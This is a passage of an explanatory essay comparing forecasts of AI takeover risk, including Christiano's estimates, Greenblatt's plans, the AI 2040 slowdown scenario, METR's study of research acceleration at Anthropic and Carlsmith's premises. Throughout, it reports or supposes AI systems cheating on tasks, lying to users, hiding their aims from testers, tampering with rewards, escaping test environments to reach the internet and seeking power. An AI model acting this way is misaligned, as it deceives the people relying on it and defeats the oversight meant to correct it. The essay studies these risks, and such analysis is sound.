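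The comparison makes it plausible that early alignment methods will be clumsy. It gives less reason to think that they will fail, since networks with sigmoids worked, though not as well as later ones. Yudkowsky's argument also requires that a clumsy method isn't good enough to control a system smarter than its makers.

Another reason, in the reviewer's summary, is that once an AI system is powerful, it could turn towards a huge number of unexpected goals, most of which people could not survive. But the number of possible goals does not show how likely each one is, because training favours some over others. The reviewer points out that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also follow instructions in programming and in other languages.

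Yudkowsky and Soares use birth control to illustrate how training can go astray. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. The reviewer answers that most people still want children, usually their own, so much of what evolution favoured has survived in a very different environment. But a partial match may not be enough for AI, because a powerful system that kept most of its training could still be dangerous if it lost its concern for human life.

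Scher and colleagues note that developers have not solved problems that look far easier than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still find inputs that make models produce what their developers tried to prevent, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

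This evidence counts against the view that alignment is nearly solved, but it does not show how often methods would fail if failure were fatal. Companies can release a chatbot that sometimes cheats because the consequences are tolerable. A company that took the risk of extinction seriously might spend much longer on the problem, or stop development. Scher and colleagues conclude only that success is "far from guaranteed". That is enough to support their case for an international halt, but it is a much weaker claim than a 90 percent chance of failure.

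The reviewer thinks the book's arguments are compatible with any probability of takeover between 10 and 90 percent. In reply, a commenter asked for the last digit of 139!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 139. The answer is zero because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who had never thought about it might give each digit the same chance. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has found an argument like this about AI, less tidy but just as hard to forget once someone has understood it.

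Being unsure about a question is a poor reason to settle near 50 percent. But while anyone who follows the argument about 139! accepts it, researchers who have studied Yudkowsky's argument for years still disagree about it, and the 139! example gives them no reason to change their minds.

### What people can learn before the critical try

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied to Yudkowsky's essay two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He complained that Yudkowsky often treated the two claims as the same.

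Christiano expected researchers to get plenty of useful feedback from building small models that reproduce alignment failures, working towards interpretability standards they cannot yet meet, and trying to answer open theoretical questions. He worried more that nothing forces developers to solve these problems before they build a dangerous system. In most engineering, a machine that doesn't work is useless to its maker, but a company can profit from an AI system that nobody has shown to be aligned. He therefore thought having to succeed on the first critical try made the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

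Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that tests teach people something, as their rocket comparison shows, but they doubt that the lessons will be enough.

Some critics of the 2025 book think that progress will be too gradual to leave a wide gap. They expect a long series of models, each slightly more capable and working with slightly more freedom than the last, so that engineers can apply lessons from one to the next. A tendency to act covertly would also develop over several generations and do visible damage well before any model could kill everyone. These critics accept that people may still fail, but they expect any failure to come as a series of growing disasters that give people repeated warnings.

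But however many steps there are, some model will be the first that could take over, and nobody can observe beforehand how models behave when a takeover would work. A capable system that wanted power would also have good reason to avoid causing the smaller disasters. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide their aims once they reach capability level X, and can take over at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods have to work up to Y. The systems they catch may also differ from those that escape notice.

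If AI systems instead become able to take over before they can hide reliably, people will probably catch several deceptive systems before one is strong enough to win. Gradual progress narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and it helps most if AI systems are slow to become good at hiding.

In early 2026 some researchers were moving towards the critics' position. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (March 2026) describes a declining belief that developers must get alignment right the first time. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argued that no new model would gain a decisive advantage over the rest, since models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut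 his estimate of AI extinction risk from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming that alignment research made no further progress.

The incidents of the following summer only partly support this optimism. Models did misbehave openly long before they could have taken over, which is consistent with the gradual view. But OpenAI's staff saw some of the signs and let the tests continue, so a series of warnings may not be enough.

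Christiano may have become less confident that progress will be gradual. A commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a slow take-off only a 40 percent chance. By his definition, take-off is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The report is second-hand, but it fits his later public statements about how fast AI is advancing.

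### Could AI systems solve alignment?

Many hopes of getting across the gap involve having AI systems do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares think this plan is self-defeating. In a passage the reviewer quotes, they argue that an AI would have to surpass the greatest human minds to solve alignment, and that nobody should trust such an AI before alignment is solved.

The reviewer disagrees that the AI would have to be so capable. In the more ambitious of two proposals, developers would create AI systems as trustworthy as the best people and run, say, 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. The copies could do more research in months than the field has done so far. Their first job might be to build an only slightly more capable successor, which would then do the same, so that no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

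The other proposal starts with AI systems that follow instructions on research tasks that would take an expert twelve months, even if they couldn't be trusted with greater power. Developers would ask these systems to build one that reliably follows instructions on tasks that would take twenty-four months. To supervise this more capable successor, many of the twelve-month systems could check one piece of its work together, or they could test it on forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers. Each new system would help build the next, which developers could trust with a wider range of work.

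The reviewer in effect wants to replace one large critical try with a series of smaller ones, and people might survive getting the earliest ones wrong. Each step has to be very reliable. If every system had an independent 95 percent chance of producing a trustworthy successor, ten handovers in a row would all succeed about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent if each chance were 99 percent. Systems that could detect a bad successor and try again would succeed more often, and systems that passed on unnoticed faults would succeed less often.

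Commenters under the review objected that the plan requires trustworthy AI systems from the start, when making AI systems trustworthy is the problem it was supposed to solve. One recalled an early experiment with human feedback in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and the human judges couldn't tell the difference. An AI doing alignment research might similarly learn to write convincing arguments for its plans, whether or not the plans work. The commenter added that Claude, Anthropic's model, still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Software can catch much of that cheating, but there is no automatic check for whether a change to an AI system makes it safer.

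The reviewer answers that a system that has learned to follow instructions on year-long research tasks would face very similar tasks once deployed, and so would gain no new powers that would test its loyalty. It might scheme anyway, but the reviewer sees no reason to be confident that it would. This is a fair reply to a claim of near-certainty, but it still leaves a large risk. The reviewer also concedes that some research has to be done in sequence, so thousands of parallel copies might not speed it up much.

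In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to assess other AI systems, which brings its own risks. ARC is working on a theoretical alternative to current alignment methods, but Christiano puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than 50.

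### Christiano's estimates in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22 percent if people made realistic efforts to prevent it, and at perhaps 50 percent if there was no policy effort. He wrote that he had little idea how serious the problem would be, and that nobody had persuaded him that takeover was the strong default. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reports that he also told the Bankless podcast there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of a takeover in which many or most people die. He did not think the danger was close. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives his forecasts for very powerful AI at the time as 15 percent by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040.

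Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, and *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gave figures for the next one and three years. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto, and an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the interview, and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an estimate for a broader outcome. Christiano says he speaks for himself and not for the board.

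| Date | Outcome | Period or condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover | realistic efforts to avoid it | 22% |
| 2023 | AI takeover | no policy effort | perhaps 50% |
| 2023 | AI takeover, with many or most people dead | no deadline reported | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | next year | 4% |
| September 2026 | catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | next three years | 15% |
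| November 2026 | AI takeover | developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | next year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | death, enslavement or collateral damage that ends normal life | next year | maybe 20% |

His estimate for a reckless path was about 50 percent in both 2023 and November 2026, but his view of how soon the danger might arrive has changed much more. He now thinks it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research within months, and that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the past decade. Developers would then have very little time to notice and fix problems.

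Christiano has come close to Yudkowsky and Soares on one conditional question. In his September statement, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it "without more robust alignment". Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses much the same condition, that superintelligence is built with current techniques and current understanding. Christiano's overall estimate is lower because he thinks developers might slow down or find better methods first.

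His November figures allow a rough calculation of the risk from superintelligence itself. If the industry doesn't slow down, he puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three, and the risk of takeover in that year at "significantly more than" 10 percent. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the risk of takeover once it exists must be well above 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 30 percent.

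Christiano considers all of these numbers imprecise. He told his audience in Toronto that he knew of no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to derive one, so any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. His estimate for the coming year also more than doubled in about two months, partly in response to evidence that other people dispute. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that METR had found AI progress at Anthropic to be very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. OpenAI then published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase on a similar measure. The magazine called Christiano's warning of a possible disaster within six months an outlier, even among people who worry about AI takeover.

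### Would anyone build it, and would everyone die?

The book's estimate of near-certain catastrophe applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. An unconditional estimate also depends on how likely that is. The sceptics in Mother Jones' report note that recent advances depended on huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. Scher and colleagues believe that an international halt would be technically feasible now but that governments lack the will to agree on one. Christiano told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted it, though he admitted that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

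Someone who thought extinction 95 percent likely if the book's condition is met, and thought that condition 80 percent likely to be met, would put the total at 76 percent. Soares distrusts estimates made by multiplying many steps together, but even this single step lowers the estimate by 19 percentage points.

A failure of alignment also doesn't have to end in takeover. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Christiano's lectures present the Hugging Face attack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their test, but they didn't see people as obstacles or have the ambition to take over completely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people disagree with Christiano mainly because they doubt that such an incident could grow until it was irreversible.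 He thinks it could, but lists several ways it might stop short. For example, a system might lose interest once it had its reward, or people might notice while they could still act.

People might survive an AI takeover. Scher and colleagues argue that they could instead go extinct, either because AI systems kill them to prevent them from building rivals or because the systems destroy what people need to live while pursuing goals unrelated to human survival. Christiano is less sure that people would die. He thinks it reasonably likely that many would die during a takeover or soon afterwards, and he would regard the loss of human self-determination as a disaster even if nobody did. Someone who was 95 percent sure of a takeover, but thought extinction and survival equally likely after it, would put the chance of extinction at about 48 percent.

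## How much do estimates fall when there is more time to correct mistakes?

Few forecasters have said how their estimates would change if people had more time. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent if governments cooperate to slow AI down for about ten years, and at 75 percent if hardly anyone makes an effort to prevent it. These cases also differ in how much effort goes into prevention, so the gap between the estimates doesn't measure the effect of time alone.

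### Greenblatt's five cases

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five cases, ordered by how much political will they need. Two of them depend on a lead, which is the time whoever is ahead can spend on safety before rivals catch up.

| Plan | What happens | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled take-off | 7% |
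| B | The US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work | between 7% and 75% |
| C | The leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then quickly hands the work over to AI systems | between 7% and 75% |
| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with little computing power and little support | between 7% and 75% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 75% |

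The errors of 2026 suggest how much could be corrected in these periods. OpenAI shut down the last version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack 64 days after staff first noticed that test agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A two-month lead would have run out before that shutdown, while nine months would have been enough to correct about four such faults one after another.

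The table doesn't show what time alone would achieve. In Plan A, AI advances slowly, but governments also want to prevent a takeover and safety researchers have plenty of resources. Plan E has none of these. To isolate the effect of time, Greenblatt would have to hold the effort constant and estimate, for example, the risk if Plan D's small team had ten years. Panels that give forecasts for different speeds of AI progress come closer to isolating it.

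It is hard to guess how much of the gap between 7 and 75 percent comes from time. Ten years would help little if nobody looked for faults, and even a large and willing team could not observe in one month a fault that takes a year to appear.

### Averaging over the cases

A forecaster can combine these five conditional estimates into a total the same way Ada and Ben combined two. In the example below, only the 7 and 75 percent risks are Greenblatt's. The three middle risks, spaced 17 percentage points apart, and all the chances are invented.

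| Plan | Risk of takeover | Chance that this case occurs | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | 5% | 0.35 points |
| B | 24% (invented) | 10% | 2.4 points |
| C | 41% (invented) | 20% | 8.2 points |
| D | 58% (invented) | 35% | 20.3 points |
| E | 75% | 30% | 22.5 points |
| Total | | 100% | about 54% |

A forecaster who accepted every risk in the table but was more hopeful about politics might give Plan A a 60 percent chance and the others 10 percent each. Their total risk would be about 24 percent. Like Ada and Ben, the two forecasters disagree only about how likely each case is.

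Greenblatt concludes from his figures that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, which depend mainly on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Plan A is much safer, but working towards Plan C can reduce risk more if it is easier to bring about. In the invented example, if moving probability from D to C is five times easier than moving it from D to A, the same effort could move 10 points to C or 2 points to A. The first lowers the total risk by 1.7 points and the second by about 1 point.

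### How AI 2040 would lengthen the time for correction

The most detailed description of a world like Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research speeds up rapidly and, by default, everyone dies. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario that is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

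In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. Neither country trusts the other, so each must be able to check what the other is doing. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make, and trace existing chips through customer records and the enormous power needs of data centres. The group thinks the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres that both countries inspect, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to get ready.

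Companies keep training AI systems, but only up to a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, when the systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment and other problems for several years. In about 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, they give the systems control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to decide policy.

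The ceiling would give people more time before harm could become irreversible, and other parts of the plan would help them notice and repair faults sooner. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor each system's actions and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Without a race, developers would have less reason to adopt methods that make a model's written reasoning unreadable. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned systems under tight control to see how they behave.

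The plan does not assume that these systems are trustworthy. For safety, it relies mainly on keeping them inside the data centres, whose outside connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet during an ordinary test. People are much more likely to be able to recover from a fault in a system that cannot get out.

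Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence. The plan therefore postpones what Yudkowsky calls the first critical try, and people would still have to succeed at it. They would know more by then, and might have help from AI systems they had good reason to trust.

Greenblatt calls the plan the best that anyone has written up, but he doesn't expect it to happen. In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says even a partial version would be useful, because verification and strong transparency would provide much of the benefit. If he is right, there are useful options between ten years and none.

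### Why the authors would not wait longer

Even if taking ten years is better than taking one, Alexander gives several reasons to stop well short of a hundred. Agreements break down. The START nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors failed to find could also be running a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but it would get there eventually. Meanwhile, chips and training methods would keep improving until someone could train a dangerous system on equipment that is easy to hide.

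Delaying AI also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers it might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 40 percent and halves with every five years of delay, while other dangers add half a percentage point a year. The sum falls to about 12 percent after seventeen years and then starts to rise. After fifty years it reaches 25 percent, nearly all of it from the other dangers. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever each extra year reduces AI risk by less than the year before, while the risk it adds from other dangers doesn't shrink. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would justify a delay of decades, but not centuries.

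Alexander's reasons against delay apply when people have to enforce it. He sees much less danger in going slowly once AI systems are fully aligned and can prevent wars and cheating. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives soon after the handover only to keep the story moving. Alexander would wait until 2100 if the trusted systems said they needed that long to be sure.

### What happens if the agreement breaks

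Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research organisation Forethought, worries about what he calls "dry tinder". While the agreement holds AI below the ceiling, the world keeps making chips. If the agreement collapses, both countries will have far more computing power than at the start and can use all of it to race. A dangerous rise in capability that would once have taken a year might then take weeks, leaving less time to correct mistakes than if they had never slowed down.

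The scenario makes this worry more serious because it combines the ceiling with explosive economic growth. In Alexander's account, Americans' yearly dividend, which is tied to computing power, rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

The reply, as Mowshowitz summarises it, relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence in which a country that breaks the agreement can expect to lose its chips. This could deter cheating, and if deterrence failed, destroying the chips would leave less computing power for AI development. But threatening to destroy a nuclear power's data centres is itself dangerous.

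A fragile agreement may still be worth having. Suppose takeover has a 50 percent chance without an agreement, 7 percent if an agreement holds and 90 percent if it breaks. If the chance of a break is x, the risk with an agreement is

0.07(1 − x) + 0.90x

This is below 50 percent as long as x is below about 52 percent. So even if a broken agreement were much worse than none, people would be better off trying for one unless it was more likely to break than to hold. All these figures except Greenblatt's 7 percent are invented, and that estimate may already include some chance that cooperation fails.

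### Whether people would use the time well

Nate Soares, whose case for near-certain extinction does not depend on fast progress, calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. In his view, the honest conclusion of their research would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, but people would be unlikely to accept this and stop.

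In Soares's view, extra time helps only if people are willing to act on bad news. The incidents of 2026 give this view some support, since OpenAI staff saw an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. But they were under commercial pressure, and the agreement is meant to remove much of it. An inspector who can halt a project without letting a rival win has less reason to explain away a warning.

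Soares would prefer a complete halt, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S. *AI 2040* is sympathetic to the idea but argues that such an agreement would be unstable, because people would give up the benefits of AI and get nothing in return. Soares sees one way Plan A could save people. If they were unusually competent and lucky, the research might produce evidence that persuaded world leaders to switch to a halt. Both sides would welcome an agreement to slow down, and they disagree mainly about how people should use the extra time.

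Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the plan and helped improve it, would like the handover to AI systems to be slower. Mowshowitz says the authors would too. Ngo also calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and complains that readers can't easily tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the two. The distinction affects any risk estimate, because a forecaster has to know whether the authors expect China's agreement, for example, or only hope for it.

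The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejects the premise. He sees a gulf between himself and people who believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and he finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. If Lee is right, AI will not suddenly become able to do irreversible harm, and ordinary correction will have time to work. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, since it would impose heavy burdens for no reason. The disagreement with Lee is therefore mostly about P(N), the chance that correction will be absent, and a better agreement would not settle it.

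### METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic

A plan to gain time works only if it starts early enough. In *AI 2040*, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election and the government adopts such a plan in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. In November 2026, METR published evidence that the danger might come sooner.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes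 METR's estimate that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

At twice the pace, a year's progress takes six months. If people need two months to correct a serious error, the correction takes up a third of that time instead of a sixth. If rivals also double their pace, a six-month lead shrinks to three months, so Plan C's lead of two to nine months could shrink to between one and four and a half. If only the leading company speeds up, its lead grows, and it has more time that it could spend on safety.

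METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none could account for how long it has lasted. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers and was not yet making its most important contributions on its own.

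In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

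The headline figure depends a good deal on the method used to analyse the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and only 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

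### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which depended on the removed material. It adds that much of this material was open to several interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the METR team.

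Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because faster rivals would leave everyone less time to correct mistakes. But outsiders now have to trust METR's judgement about the size of the acceleration, since the public evidence is consistent with anything from a slight one to a large one. Mother Jones reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, but also that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

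The study also tested one of Anthropic's own warning systems. Rodriguez explains that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. If so, almost four months passed before the public heard that Anthropic had crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

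### How forecasters changed their views

In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. He and his colleagues use the term to mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now all expect such an AI to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

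METR's study was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues then extended the recent trends in several ways, and most of the resulting dates for a superhuman researcher fell between early 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

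A result that a model gave less than a 4 percent chance is a reason to doubt the model, but also the measurement, particularly when most of the evidence is secret. Greenblatt was surprised too. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, Mowshowitz reports, although his AI forecasts the year before had ranked second for accuracy among 413 entries.

These forecasts are about when AI will reach certain abilities, not how likely catastrophe is, and they bear mainly on P(N). Lifland and colleagues do believe that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would leave people in an extremely bad position. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement like the one in *AI 2040*. The pause has become necessary to their plan because an agreement that begins in 2029 would come two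 years after the date they now expect.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work. She concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She expects AI systems produced by such a feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower humanity easily. She also agreed with sceptics that the debate badly needs more and better evidence.

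The study made Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, even without more computing power. The second conclusion matters more for correcting mistakes, because people could adapt to a steady pace of progress, even a doubled one, but not to one that kept rising.

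Mowshowitz thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below, and thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control of its future that year. He would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters rely too much on tests with clear right answers and that real work is messier. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles much shorter research tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's,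 so research could still be speeding up there. But his evidence counts against the idea that every leading developer will soon be moving too fast to correct its mistakes.

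## How is a probability built from separate steps, and where does correction enter?

Greenblatt estimated the risk of takeover for whole scenarios. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith instead split one path to catastrophe into six steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied them together. Readers who disagree with his total can find the step they disagree about. They can also adjust the probabilities of the steps that depend on correction and see how much the total changes.

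### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

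| Premise | What has to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
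| Large failures | Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He would add one or two percentage points for cases that don't fit all six premises, such as someone building a dangerous system out of curiosity.

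The alignment premise refers to systems that look worth deploying, because nobody would deliberately release a useless one. Carlsmith imagines scientists engineering chimpanzees far cleverer than people, which will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people and would take power if it got them more food. In a pandemic, some people would use them anyway, and those who refused would fall behind their rivals.

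He gives this premise only 40 percent because developers might remove many dangerous tendencies by training hard against any power-seeking they can observe. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless the systems deceive their testers.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent, but he gave no new probabilities for the premises. Doubling the probability for alignment difficulty to 80 percent would have been enough, and so would doubling the one for disempowerment. The first change would mean that a failure of alignment is harder to prevent than he had thought, and the second that it is harder to recover from.

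Carlsmith did not want readers to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### How warnings could prevent a catastrophe

Carlsmith devotes a chapter to what happens if people deploy a misaligned system. Some corrections would be easy. A laboratory might notice that a system had tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, and shut it down. A system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to remove.

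He expects the first warnings to come from fairly weak systems, because such systems are worse at predicting when people will catch them. They might lie, break out of a test environment, gain access to resources without permission or tamper with their own rewards. Researchers might also provoke such behaviour deliberately in controlled settings. Early warnings are more useful than late ones because weaker systems are easier to contain and people have more time to work out what went wrong.

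The incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, closely match this description. Carlsmith wrote five years earlier that such behaviour should make people very worried about the methods used to build the systems.

After a serious incident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or reach international agreements. A frightening enough failure could even lead to a worldwide ban that had previously seemed impossible. Carlsmith points out that people have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, possibly to their detriment, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons.

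A system that seeks power may also fail to get it. It might need computing power, money, laboratories or human workers, and the people opposing it would have their own AI systems. It might also have to compete with other misaligned systems. These obstacles would make disempowerment less likely even if people were slow to respond.

### Why the warnings might not be enough

Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings is too optimistic, even if AI advances gradually. Like Wentworth, he worries that developers will correct the behaviour they see without fixing its cause. Penalising a model for lying may even help it learn which lies developers would detect.

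Warnings could also become rarer as systems become more capable, even if alignment has not improved. A system clever enough to see why power would be useful may also see that people would catch it seeking power. The period of open misbehaviour could therefore be very short or never happen. People might see newer systems behaving well and conclude that older ones misbehaved only because they were less capable.

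Even if everyone understood the danger, some developers might go ahead because they thought the risk was small or worth taking. A safe method may also be more expensive or produce a less capable system, a disadvantage known as an "alignment tax". Developers who accept it could fall behind those who don't, including when they need their own AI systems to defend against dangerous ones.

A misaligned system already in use might also behave well for years and act only once other misaligned systems had thrown society into disorder.

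Rapid progress would make all of these problems worse, partly because a lead of a few months would bring a larger advantage in capability. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI system could hold that lead.

### How much the total rises without correction

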